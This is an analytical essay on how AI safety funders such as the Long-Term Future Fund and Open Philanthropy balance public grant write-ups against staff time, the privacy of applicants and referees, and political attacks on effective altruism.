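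For the later round of 15 grants, worth $471,000, Habryka explained that internal restructuring, fundraising and discussions about the fund's scope had left too little time for the usual detail. Many of these write-ups are only a few sentences long, but they still contain reasons that a reader could disagree with. He recommended $10,000 for Joe Collman to study AI safety mostly because of referrals, and because he trusted the researcher who would guide the work. He recommended $20,000 for Roam Research, which makes note-taking software, but expected this to be the fund's last grant to the company because it could look for money elsewhere.

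The fund then grew much faster than its staff. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Bergal had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications, which she thought brought in better projects but also gave managers many more deadlines. Applications also increased after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded similar work.

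Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. The fund switched to a grants database, and she hoped individual managers would still publish their reasoning. She wrote that, in hindsight, it was obvious they would not do so unless she actively encouraged it.

The fund published another report in 2023, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covered 16 months, 327 grants and $12.16 million in payments. Fifteen grants got a few paragraphs each. Nearly all the others got one sentence, apart from those whose recipients had asked the fund not to report them publicly. The oldest grants were about a year and a half old when the report came out.

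Some of the longer entries also leave out explanations because the writer ran out of time. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research by Alexander Turner, although he disagreed with much of Turner's research direction. He thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years and wanted to explain how Turner's work had changed his mind, but wrote that he lacked the space and time. Readers got his conclusion and a general reason, but not that explanation, which another funder would probably have found most useful.

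One forum user offered to help pay for an assistant for the fund's managers. Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund's parent project, EA Funds, doubted that assistants would speed things up much, because the managers themselves had to write up why they had decided to fund something.

Zhang later showed that one person could still do much of the work. After joining EA Funds full-time, he wrote most of the next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), which covered 141 grants over 11 months. He also revived reporting at the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds. According to Zhang, that fund had deliberately given reports a low priority so its managers could focus on good evaluations, and he tried to streamline the process so that regular reports would not take up that time again. But Zhang was an experienced grantmaker who could explain his own decisions, whereas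 an assistant would have had to interview the managers.

### Counting words per thousand dollars

Some donors thought funders had taken the time argument too far. Vasco Grilo, a donor to the Long-Term Future Fund, looked at the write-up of the largest grant in each of Open Philanthropy's 30 focus areas (Grilo 2024, *Should the main text of the write-ups of Open Philanthropy's large grants*). He counted the paragraphs in each, leaving out headings and standard lines such as the investigator's name. The average grant was $14.2 million, and the average text was 2.5 paragraphs long. For 23 of the 30 grants, it was a single paragraph.

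Grilo then compared EA Funds with Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches ideas for new charities, recruits founders and gives them their first funding. Its four 2023 reports on ideas in global health averaged 11,700 words, and the charities it started that year received an average of $143,000, which works out to 81.8 words per $1,000. His figure for EA Funds was 1.57 words, so Charity Entrepreneurship appeared to share about 52 times as much information per dollar.

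Zhang replied that the figures didn't look consistent, and he seems to have been right. For EA Funds, Grilo apparently calculated the words per $1,000 for each grant and then averaged the results, which lets very small grants raise the figure. For Charity Entrepreneurship, he divided average length by average amount, and the same method gives EA Funds only 0.19 words per $1,000, a gap of more than 400 times. Grilo's figures also covered only the one-sentence entries in the database. The table adds the 2023 report, which Zhang put at 13,000 words.

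| Text counted | Words per item | Average amount | Words per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity Entrepreneurship's reports, 2023 | 11,700 | $143,000 | 81.8 |
| EA Funds database, averaging each grant's ratio | 14.4 | $76,000 | 1.57 |
| EA Funds database, average length divided by average amount | 14.4 | $76,000 | 0.19 |
| Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report | 40 | $37,000 | 1.1 |

The gap is huge by any of these methods, but it mostly reflects the kind of work each organisation does. Zhang pointed out that Charity Entrepreneurship wrote perhaps four to eight reports a year, while the Long-Term Future Fund alone made about 200 grants. Charity Entrepreneurship listed 19 people on its website, and much of their job was to research ideas in depth before anyone started a charity. EA Funds had two full-time employees and some contractors. Charity Entrepreneurship's reports were also about ideas,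 such as a type of health programme, and didn't really evaluate the people who received the money.

Zhang also thought that word counts were a bad measure of information, since anyone can write thousands of uninformative words, especially with a language model. He suggested asking donors what they knew about each organisation and predicted that they would know more about the Long-Term Future Fund. He had been posting about EA Funds roughly once a month, and each post got 1,000 to 5,000 views. Nobody in the discussion had survey results to test his prediction.

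Grilo accepted that word counts were a far from ideal measure, and said he had never expected every funder to match Charity Entrepreneurship. He wanted EA Funds to write between a few paragraphs and a page on more of its grants, or to publish a few studies of how past grants had turned out. His better evidence for this is that the 2023 report gave any reasons for only 15 of 327 grants.

### An illustrative time budget

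No funder discussed here seems to have published how long a typical grant write-up takes, so the following figures are only illustrative. They are based on four hours for a detailed write-up of about a page, five minutes for a one-sentence entry, a working year of 2,000 hours, and the 263 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in its busiest reported year.

| Plan for 263 grants | Hours | Share of one working year |
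|---|---|---|
| A detailed write-up for every grant | 1,052 | 53% |
| Detailed write-ups for a tenth, one sentence for the rest | 124 | 6% |
| Detailed write-ups for 15, one sentence for the rest | 81 | 4% |
| One sentence for every grant | 22 | 1% |

A large foundation could spare half a working year of staff time, but the Long-Term Future Fund was tiny. It had the equivalent of around 1.5 full-time staff, according to an answer in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang, 2023). That is about 3,000 hours a year, or less than three and a half hours for each of the 878 applications, including administration. A four-hour write-up would have taken longer than the average time available to evaluate an application. Austin Chen of Manifund later noted in an informal guide to funders that the managers who weren't full-time volunteered about ten hours a month. At that rate,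 a manager who finished two write-ups a month would have two hours left to evaluate applications.

The managers had a good case against writing up every grant in detail, but a much weaker one against writing up a tenth of them. That would have taken about 100 hours more than writing one sentence for each, or roughly 3% of the fund's staff time. This assumes four hours per write-up, which is a guess, but doubling it would raise the share to only about 7%. Still, those hours would have come from a few people who were already late with decisions. Applicants waited about two months on average in 2023, although half heard within about a month.

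Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, made 226 public AI safety grants in 2025, and write-ups at four hours each would take 904 hours. The grants averaged almost $1.8 million, nearly fifty times the average in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 report, so a write-up that took the same time would use about a fiftieth as much staff time per dollar granted. Coefficient Giving's investigators already write an internal case for most grants.

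Even at Open Philanthropy, very few people may be able to write or check a public page about a grant. In the replies to Zhang's invitation, a grantmaker there described many colleagues as extremely short of time. Only one person at the organization was then working full-time on grants for technical AI safety research, and writing every public page about those grants would probably have delayed some decisions. Someone else could do most of the work, as happened after 2016, but she would still have had to explain her reasons and check the result. This is a reason to keep the pages short, and perhaps to write only some of them, but it doesn't explain why the text for a $28 million grant is only three sentences long.

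### Reports or more grants

Bergal described a trade-off between adding to the field's shared knowledge and making more good grants. She had always found the case for making more grants more convincing for this fund, and thought dropping the reports had been a good decision, though she wrote that others could reasonably disagree. Parikh similarly argued that writing reports took time away from approving grants, supporting grantees and looking for better applicants. He also thought the fund had less of a duty to be transparent because a large share of its money came from Open Philanthropy.

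Zhang asked his critics which of his own posts he should drop to make time for write-ups. He thought that writing up every grant made by EA Funds would mean 500 to 1,000 pages a year, and that he would probably have to write them himself. The question was fair because some of his posts also helped donors. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, for example, describes invented but typical grants to show donors what the Long-Term Future Fund would support at different levels of income. Donors can learn from such a post what standard the fund's managers mean to apply, but they need to see some real decisions to check whether the managers apply it.

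Publishing the applications would take the least staff time of anything the critics proposed. Manifund already does this. Chen estimated that an application contains about 70% of the context a grantmaker has, and guessed that at least 80% of applications in this field would be suitable for publication. Zhang said that EA Funds had started working on something similar, but made no promises. Zhang also said that rejected applications might be more useful to publish than successful ones.

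Publishing an application requires almost no writing from the funder, but someone still has to get permission and remove private details. The application also contains the applicant's case for the money. The missing 30% presumably includes the references and the manager's doubts, which are most of what distinguishes an evaluation from an application. A manager could add two or three sentences like those Habryka wrote about Roam Research. At ten minutes per grant, that would take about 44 hours for 263 grants.

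Another forum user, Jason, suggested writing up a random 10% of grants, chosen after the fund had made its decisions. Donors could then judge the usual quality of the fund's work without reading about every grant. Grilo thought this would be more than half as valuable as writing up every grant in detail. The fund had already tried something similar in a post for donors. It picked grants at random from several quality tiers but wrote only a few paragraphs about each.

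Grilo wanted larger grants to have a higher chance of being selected for a public write-up, because they account for most of the money. Jason worried that managers would then know in advance which decisions the public was likely to see, and preferred a compromise between equal odds and odds based on size. Grilo had first proposed that Open Philanthropy write longer texts for its large grants, for example those of at least $1 million. For a funder with a few very large grants, that rule covers most of the money in relatively few pages. It would have done little at the Long-Term Future Fund, where most grants were far smaller.

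### The fund's closure

In August 2026 Parikh announced that he and the other managers were stepping back and that the Long-Term Future Fund would close. Since the fund began in 2017, other funders had started making many small AI safety grants, and people at AI companies were now preparing to give away billions of dollars. The managers also had other work they thought would do more good. Parikh added that many of the grants he had found most exciting were legally complicated or risky for the fund's parent charity, and took a disproportionate amount of time.

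He did not think "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck in spending those billions well. He thought it was more important for people in AI safety to get better at noticing important considerations that others had underrated, and to act on them.

This weakens the argument that writing reports only takes time away from grantmaking. If the field mainly lacks good judgement about what to fund, an hour spent explaining a surprising decision to other funders may add more than an extra hour of evaluation. For example, Habryka had changed his mind about the research behind Turner's grant but never found time to explain why. However, nobody has shown that write-ups improve other people's grantmaking, and a long report on routine grants probably wouldn't.

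Parikh was also writing about how to spend billions in 2026, whereas Bergal was writing in 2023, when hundreds of applicants were waiting for a handful of part-time managers. Parikh still thought that small grants needed focused, dedicated staff. And the managers were leaving because they had better uses for their time, which suggests that the time of people with the right judgement is still scarce, even if evaluators' time in general is not. New donors can pay researchers to interview these people, check facts and clear the text, but they can't easily get more time from the experienced grantmakers who have to explain the decisions.

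Parikh explained that the successor fund would have a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Before the old fund closed, a donor who wanted to examine that judgement could read a few paragraphs about some of its grants, but only a one-sentence project description for most.

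## Confidentiality for applicants, grantees and referees

A funder with plenty of time to write still has to decide what it can fairly publish about other people. In the 2014 post on transparency that Open Philanthropy later republished, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell could rarely describe its own results without describing someone else's, because its job was to recommend other organisations. If GiveWell admits that a recommendation turned out badly, readers also learn that a particular charity did worse than expected. Karnofsky thought such admissions were often especially useful to learn from, but he feared that good organisations would avoid GiveWell if working with it put them at risk.

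### How GiveWell negotiated with charities

GiveWell tried to settle most confidentiality questions with charities before it published anything. Few charities had dealt with such an open funder, so telling them that GiveWell valued transparency was not enough. Some underestimated how much it planned to write, and others feared it would disclose things carelessly. Staff sent them earlier pages, such as the 2013 updates on the Against Malaria Foundation, and often tried to agree with them on a first write-up before making a grant or recommendation. Senior people on both sides often took part in these talks. In 2014 GiveWell was working on a more formal procedure, based on an agreement it had negotiated with the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American nonprofit.

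Charities could also comment on later drafts, and these discussions took weeks or months. GiveWell was generally reluctant to publish a text that made a charity very uncomfortable, so staff would keep revising the wording until it worried the charity less but still conveyed the important parts of their opinion. They could then reuse the agreed wording to answer donors' questions.

A charity could also take back private information at any time, including the fact that it had taken part. Some candidates for GiveWell's list of top charities withdrew very early, and others withdrew after reading a draft. GiveWell might then report only that the charity had declined to participate. Readers can't tell whether the charity turned down the first interview or left because of a damaging draft. Donors therefore risk being unfair to a charity if they treat "declined" as a bad sign, and missing a serious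 problem if they ignore it.

GiveWell could let charities withdraw because it needed only a short list of charities. If an AI safety funder required the same openness and a promising research group refused, the funder would have to give up the grant or make it privately. Karnofsky thought openness would take much less effort if it were even moderately common among funders, since charities would then know what to expect.

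### Whom a published evaluation can hurt

Many AI safety grants go to individuals, who may have more to lose from a published doubt than a large charity does. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 report, for example, Zhang and colleagues explained a $40,680 grant to a named master's student at Stanford. They praised his grades and his leadership of a student group, but added that some of the fund's managers were sceptical of his proposed research. A future employer who searches for his name can find both comments.

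Even a database entry can reveal too much about some grantees. If someone gets a grant for mental health support, readers can infer something about that person's health from the stated purpose. The funder can only protect that person by leaving out the name or the purpose, whereas leaving out its doubts is enough to protect a student it was unsure about.

Small organisations depend on a few funders, who may read each other's opinions. The same 2024 report describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains about 15 websites and other projects for people interested in AI safety. One manager strongly supported the grant, but two others who looked at it closely were not convinced. Some managers thought the group might be doing too many things at once, and that newcomers who saw its work first might think less of the whole field. The fund made the grant after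 a vote, partly because it tends to approve grants when one manager is very excited and the others are neutral. Donors learned a lot from this about how the fund makes decisions, but the group now has to raise money from people who can read that some of the fund's managers questioned the quality of its work.

Rejected applicants would run similar risks without getting any money. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in the 11 months to March 2024, so a complete public record of its decisions would have included 666 rejections. Gurwitz, Milanesi and Koenig (2014), in *Grant Application Review*, looked at the websites of 27 public research funders around the world and found that none published the names of unsuccessful applicants. They inferred that the funders wanted to protect these applicants' reputations, and recommended publishing summaries of the reviews only for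 successful proposals.

Some researchers still want funders to publish rejected applications. Scientists often fear that rivals would steal their ideas, but according to *Research funders should be more transparent*, a published application would show who had the idea first. Other funders could also find projects to support. These are good arguments for publishing applications with the applicant's permission, but not for publishing the funder's reasons for rejecting them, which might deter other funders.

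### Whether referees would still be candid

Funders often ask experts for private opinions of an applicant. Zhang did this for an anonymised $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnology. He asked an academic in the field for frank feedback, then checked the reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia. He wrote in the public report that both were positive about the approach and the applicant, but he did not name them. An unfavourable opinion would have been harder to publish, because when only a few people know a subject well, an applicant may be able to guess who wrote a criticism even if the funder removes the name.

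Research funders have much more experience with referees, but most keep reviews private. None of the 27 funders in the survey by Gurwitz and colleagues published its final assessments, even of the proposals it funded, although 18 published scientific abstracts. Gurwitz and colleagues thought funders feared publication would discourage honest reviews. They inferred this from the funders' policies and did not test it.

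Many funders share a review with the applicant but not the reviewer's name. *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review* (Schroter, Groves and Højgaard, 2010) reports on a questionnaire sent to 57 organisations that fund biomedical research, about half of which answered. Of the 27 that used outside reviewers, 21 hid the reviewers' names from applicants and 16 let applicants read the full reviews after the decision, so at least ten did both. This suggests that referees will let applicants read their criticism, at least if they don't have to sign it. But the survey did not examine whether they would have been blunter in a completely private review.

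There seems to be little direct evidence from grants on what happens when funders go further. CoARA's *Fully open peer-review* (2026), a guide from an international coalition for reforming research assessment, says the practice is still uncommon in research funding. It warns that reviewers may avoid raising concerns, especially about famous applicants, but gives no measurements. It suggests asking reviewers more specific questions so that they feel less personally responsible for raising a problem. According to *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, a qualitative study in France, applicants often think that naming reviewers would make reviews more objective, while reviewers often think the opposite. The study called for research on how open review affects grants.

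Journals have tested this more directly. In a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 245 of 322 reviewers (76%) agreed to sign their reports. The 77 who refused may have included some of the harshest critics. The signed reviews scored 5.5% higher for quality, were more courteous and were more likely to recommend publication. A randomised trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found no significant difference in quality. So named reviewers may write equally good reports but give kinder verdicts, and a funder needs honest verdicts to choose between applicants.

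The Discovery Stack Pilot, a test of a new way to review scientific manuscripts, let reviewers choose whether to give their names. About half did, including 73% of trainees but 47% of senior researchers. The reasons reviewers gave most often for staying anonymous were that they knew the authors or feared professional repercussions. Both reasons probably apply strongly in AI safety, where a referee may know the applicant personally and later need a job or a grant from the same people.

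Other findings are mixed. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of earlier research, covers a survey of 12 software engineering reviewers, most of whom expected to write "bland and cautious" reviews if they were not anonymous. It also covers a study of actual reviews, in which identifying the reviewers did not appreciably change how much they hedged. I would give more weight to the actual reviews than to the expectations of 12 people, but neither study was about grants.

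Most of this research is about naming referees, and a funder can publish its reasons without naming them. Open Philanthropy did this with its unsigned reviews of MIRI's papers, but those were about mathematics. A referee might be much less willing to let a funder publish, even unsigned, a comment that an applicant is unreliable or hard to work with. The need for candour is a good reason to withhold names and some personal references, but a weaker reason for a funder to withhold its own conclusions, which it can usually state without revealing who influenced them.

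### EA Funds makes reports optional

In November 2021, Bergal and a colleague announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* that any applicant could ask not to have a public report. Bergal explained that several people had said they weren't applying because of the reports. Some might worry about future jobs, or need money for mental health support. She wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and thought the benefit of funding more people outweighed the loss of transparency.

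Asking for privacy would very rarely affect the decision for those two groups, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chance of getting a grant. If EA Funds was uncomfortable making a grant privately with its donors' money, it might ask to pass the application to private donors or another large funder.

A donor later pointed out that larger organisations couldn't count on this promise of privacy, and that the announcement hadn't warned them. EA Funds was then part of Effective Ventures, a UK charity whose annual accounts generally named organisations that had received grants above £25,000. Zhang replied that he thought EA Funds typically referred such grants to private donors, and apologised for the uncertainty and delay this might cause. Another commenter expected nearly all the private grants to go to individuals, whom the accounts did not name.

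Some donors objected within weeks. A forum user, DevonFritz, said he would be sceptical of grants for personal mental health support as a way to improve the long-term future. He would be less likely to donate if the fund made them, but couldn't know whether it did if they were secret. Bergal liked his suggestion that the fund describe such grants without names, but wanted grantees to have as much privacy as they chose. The following April another user, jayquigley, said the policy made him less likely to donate too, and worried about money disappearing into "mysterious black holes".

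Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, answered that EA Funds mostly suited donors who were happy to rely on its managers' judgement. He admitted that trying to serve grantees well might keep it from serving donors as well as possible. RobertJones, another user, replied that Giving What We Can was recommending funds to "most people", and that the first four of the eight funds on its list belonged to EA Funds. Most people had no way to judge the managers. None of the fund pages listed the possibility of unreported grants as a reason to give elsewhere.

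The criticism became sharper after FTX collapsed in November 2022. One user asked whether EA Funds had reconsidered how far the public should trust organisations that didn't disclose where their money went. A commenter complained that, for all anyone knew, the managers could be giving money to their friends. The suggestion that his work might be a con hurt Zhang, but he realised he could hardly disprove it without sophisticated audits and information he didn't have. He assumed the parent charity and the large funders had good auditors, but he had not checked.

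One commenter suggested letting people donate only to publicly reported grants. Someone replying for EA Funds said this would change nothing, because other donors' money would cover the private ones. That is true if enough donors leave their money unrestricted. If a tenth of the fund's spending were private, the restriction would matter only once more than nine-tenths of the money carried it. But the commenter was also right that an ordinary donation lets the fund make more grants of every kind, including private ones.

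### How many grantees chose privacy

The Long-Term Future Fund's 2024 report shows how often grantees used the option. Some asked the fund to leave out their names, and others asked it to publish nothing about their grants. The shares below are based on the fund's totals of 141 grants and $5,363,105 paid out.

| What the grantee asked for | Grantees | Share of grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
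| No name in the report | 25 | 18% | $790,251 | 15% |
| No public report | 13 | 9% | $529,819 | 10% |
| Either kind of privacy | 38 | 27% | $1,320,070 | 25% |
| Neither | 103 | 73% | $4,043,035 | 75% |

The total for anonymous grants may be too low, because the 25 entries marked "Anonymous" in the same report add up to about $1.01 million, which would be 19% of the money paid out. Perhaps the fund had not yet paid some of the listed grants in full, since it recommended about $6.29 million in the period but paid out less.

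During the previous 16 months, 52 of 327 grants (16%), worth $1.41 million or 12% of the money, had no public report at the grantee's request. The share of grants with no report fell to 9% in the later period, possibly because more people chose to leave out only their names. Someone replying for EA Funds had told worried donors that the "vast majority" of projects did not opt out and that only a very small number of grants went unreported. The first claim is reasonable, but the second understates a share of about one grant in six. The fund also referred two applications worth $501,000 to other funders in the earlier period, but did not say whether privacy was the reason.

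For grants without names, donors could see the amount, the month and a description of the work, but not whether the recipient had the skills to do it or was a friend of one of the managers. More than half of these grants were for $17,000 or less. But the largest grant in the whole list, $275,000 for a platform to study the inner workings of language models, was also anonymous.

Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants over the previous year. He thought anonymity was meant for sensitive personal matters and, less often, for work with dangerous information. He suspected that some people now used it because having a publicly known funder can be annoying. He understood why individuals did this, but thought it made it harder for everyone to judge what was going on. At least one other manager disagreed.

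The list gives his suspicion some support. Only four of the 25 anonymous grants were clearly related to biosecurity, and none of the descriptions mentions mental health. Most were for research, study or travel, much like the grants to people who let the fund name them. But a description doesn't show why someone wanted privacy. Two of the grants, for example, paid for career changes, and the recipients may not have wanted their current employers to know.

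### Lost applicants and lost donors

Some people won't apply to a fund that requires public reports, but some donors will leave if the reports are optional. Nobody seems to have measured either loss well.

For applicants, the best evidence is Bergal's statement that several people had stayed away. She gave no number, and the later growth in applications is weak evidence because it had other causes too. In 2023 and 2024, 27% of grantees chose some privacy. That is roughly the largest share of grants the fund would have lost if named reports had been compulsory, since many of those grantees would probably have accepted a report if they had to. EA Funds could have found out by asking applicants on its form whether they would still apply without the privacy option.

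The quality of the lost projects also matters. Zhang thought the anonymous biotechnology grant might have been the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year, and that the grantee could do the work unusually discreetly. But the $17,000 only topped up money the grantee had already found elsewhere for most of the period, so the project might have gone ahead in a slightly smaller form without the fund.

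The evidence on donors comes mostly from forum comments. At least two people said they would be less likely to give, and another said he could move his donations to GiveWell. They didn't say how much they had been giving, and people with no objection had little reason to comment. According to EA Funds, a relatively small share of donors provided most of its money, so losing a few small donors may not have changed its budget much. Losing donors became a bigger concern in August 2023, when the Long-Term Future Fund began to distance itself from Open Philanthropy and expected to depend more on individual donations. Figures on how many regular donors stopped giving after the 2021 announcement would help, although the collapse of FTX a year later would make them hard to interpret.

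I think the opt-out was probably worth having for individuals, since three-quarters of the money went to grantees who agreed to be named. It was less suitable for large grants to organisations, where donors have more at stake and the recipient is less likely to have a private reason for secrecy. EA Funds slightly preferred established organisations that agreed to public reporting, which is consistent with this distinction.

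However, a public report usually meant only an entry in the fund's list, describing the grant in words the grantee had submitted with the application. Someone who accepts that might still object to a published paragraph about the managers' doubts, so the 73% doesn't show how many people would accept a full evaluation.

That is the harder problem for a funder like Coefficient Giving, which already names most recipients. A research group that has just received $28 million can tolerate a published reservation much more easily than a student can. The funder could also agree on the wording with the recipient before making the grant, as GiveWell did.

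## Opponents, political attack and hazardous information

A funder and a grantee can agree on every word of a write-up and still decide not to publish it, because some readers may want the grantee to fail and a few might use the information to do harm. AI safety funders now have many opponents, including people in the White House, and the attacks of the last three years show what kind of material these opponents use.

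### The argument from controversy

In his 2016 post on openness, Karnofsky warned that publishing too much about a contested cause could damage the work, especially in policy, because opponents might learn a grantee's plans. Suppose a policy group plans to persuade a few committee members before the committee votes on a bill. If the funder publishes this plan as its reason for the grant, lobbyists on the other side can visit the same members first.

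He also thought that people who opposed Open Philanthropy's goals might harass it, though he gave no examples. And he worried that many people would misread its reasoning. On AI safety, for example, some would think it was alarmist and hostile to technology, and others that it was obsessed with technology and too sure of itself. Being misread could hurt its reputation, which would discourage good candidates from working there and other organisations from taking its money or partnering with it. Experts might also give it less useful feedback. He believed it had largely managed these risks so far, but only by putting a lot of time and care into its public statements.

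For the same reasons, Karnofsky wrote, even the date, amount and recipient of a grant could be sensitive. One line in a database might reveal that a funder had started funding work on a particular bill. In such cases Open Philanthropy would generally hold back the entry "until and unless" it had found a good way to communicate about the grant. He expected this to happen rarely. But the rule had no deadline, and a delayed grant could stay out of the database for good. Outsiders can't distinguish a delayed entry from a grant that never happened, so they can't check how rare the delays are.

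### Politico and the policy fellows

AI safety faced its first big test in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, part of a series by the reporter Brendan Bordelon. *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*, an outside list, describes the series as an investigation of nonprofits connected with AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many AI safety donors have ties to the movement.

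Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics feared that the fellows would distract Congress from the harm AI was already doing by focusing it on distant catastrophes. They also suspected that licences for advanced AI, which several experts at organisations Open Philanthropy funded supported, would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president.

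Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, answered that it had never actively helped screen, train or place the fellows. He said that financial interests did not motivate the funder or its grantees, and that licences would burden the richest companies most. But he would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million, because the number was still changing. Horizon's director said the programme pursued no particular policy goals, but did not answer when Politico asked what share of its current money came from Open Philanthropy.

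Much of the story came from material the organisations had published themselves. Horizon's website showed where its fellows worked, and a page on Open Philanthropy's site said that fellows would help draft legislation. Politico also listed the kind of information that a grants database contains, including think-tank grants of $15.5 million to RAND that spring and $97 million over several years to a centre at Georgetown University.

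An older Google document, last updated in August 2022, was more awkward. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Politico contrasted the first statement with the two organisations' statements that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk, and noted that the wording had since disappeared from a Horizon page about the fellowship. This is fairly good evidence for Karnofsky's worry about misreading, since a sentence about the programme's purpose was treated as a sign of a hidden agenda. But Politico found the sentence anyway, and its disappearance from the Horizon page became part of the story.

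The article also revealed one person's tactics, but these came from a private email and would probably not have appeared in an ordinary grant write-up. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, had emailed a licensing proposal to people in another funder's network. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked them to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final.

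Several critics complained mainly about concealment. One former congressman wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". A few days later Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence in Washington. That was an odd word for a programme with a public list of fellows, but Open Philanthropy had made it easier to say this by refusing to disclose its total spending on the fellowship. It could have published a page explaining why it funded the fellowship, how much it had spent and how it stayed out of placements. That would have answered several of Politico's questions in advance, but it wouldn't have satisfied people who think private donors shouldn't pay congressional staff at all.

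Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any return on his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Tuna later told Forbes India that the couple had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. Moving it probably answered the conflict-of-interest charge better than any explanation of the grants could have.

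Donors who disclose nothing can avoid this sort of coverage. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced one new institute's funding through a parent organisation to a $2.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The founder of another group, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, said only that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and Matsakis could not name them. Open Philanthropy was more exposed than those donors because it published the names and amounts a reporter needs to trace a network, but often gave few of the reasons that might have explained the network.

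Public bodies can also be criticized for disclosing too little. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Alarmed Over Lack of AI Grant Transparency* (2023) reports that in December 2023, House committee members from both parties complained solely that they could find no public information on how a new federal AI safety institute would choose outside groups to fund. The agency in charge said it had made no decisions. Taxpayers can, however, demand more of a government than of a private foundation.

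### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) in the company's legal fight with Elon Musk, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The groups called the demands too broad and saw them as intimidation.

The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI asked about the groups' contacts and funders, especially Musk, and about private communications on SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency. It also reports that Jason Kwon, speaking for OpenAI, said the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

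Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups, denied that Musk funded Encode or was involved with the bill. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, he granted that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about Encode's funders, but he objected to its demand for all his private messages about the bill.

Calvin's complaint supports the argument about tactics. A powerful company wanted to see a group's messages about a bill while the group was campaigning for rules on such companies. Those messages show whom the group is trying to persuade and how. If a funder published the same information, its grantee's opponents could get it without going to court.

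The question about Musk is different, because a list of donors could have largely answered it. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another of the groups, said it had never taken Musk's money and would have been happy to tell OpenAI so. According to a repost of a press report, *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, he also said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. That is serious damage to a small nonprofit, but it came from the subpoena and the news about it, not from any funder's write-up.

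Keeping an evaluation private also protects it less from a subpoena than from a reporter. A court can limit what a company may ask for, but a document isn't exempt just because it is unpublished. A funder might have to hand over an internal evaluation that contains blunt remarks about a grantee's political plans.

### Attacks from officials and campaigners

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he called a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy rejected the apocalyptic framing and stressed AI's potential, according to a summary of the article,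 *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

Attacks became more common in 2026. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* objected to Open Philanthropy's support for Tarbell, which places AI reporters in newsrooms and pays their salaries. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* accused donors of using safety groups to "launder donor intent". In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts* announced a letter asking the FBI and the president's science advisers about foreign campaigns against American data centres. One of the chairmen said Americans deserved to know who was "bankrolling" the campaigns. The announcement shows that members of Congress are interested in who pays for opposition to AI, though it doesn't accuse Coefficient Giving.

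In September 2026 the Department of Defense posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", seemingly unprompted, according to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a White House memo that month called the movement catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. The memo also accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", presumably a reference to charities that try to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp.

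The memo's line about shrimp comes from AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), which also interviewed Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Robinson agreed with part of Karnofsky's diagnosis, saying the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". But he drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that the movement should explain itself better, and he saw the attention as a chance to open up because people had become curious.

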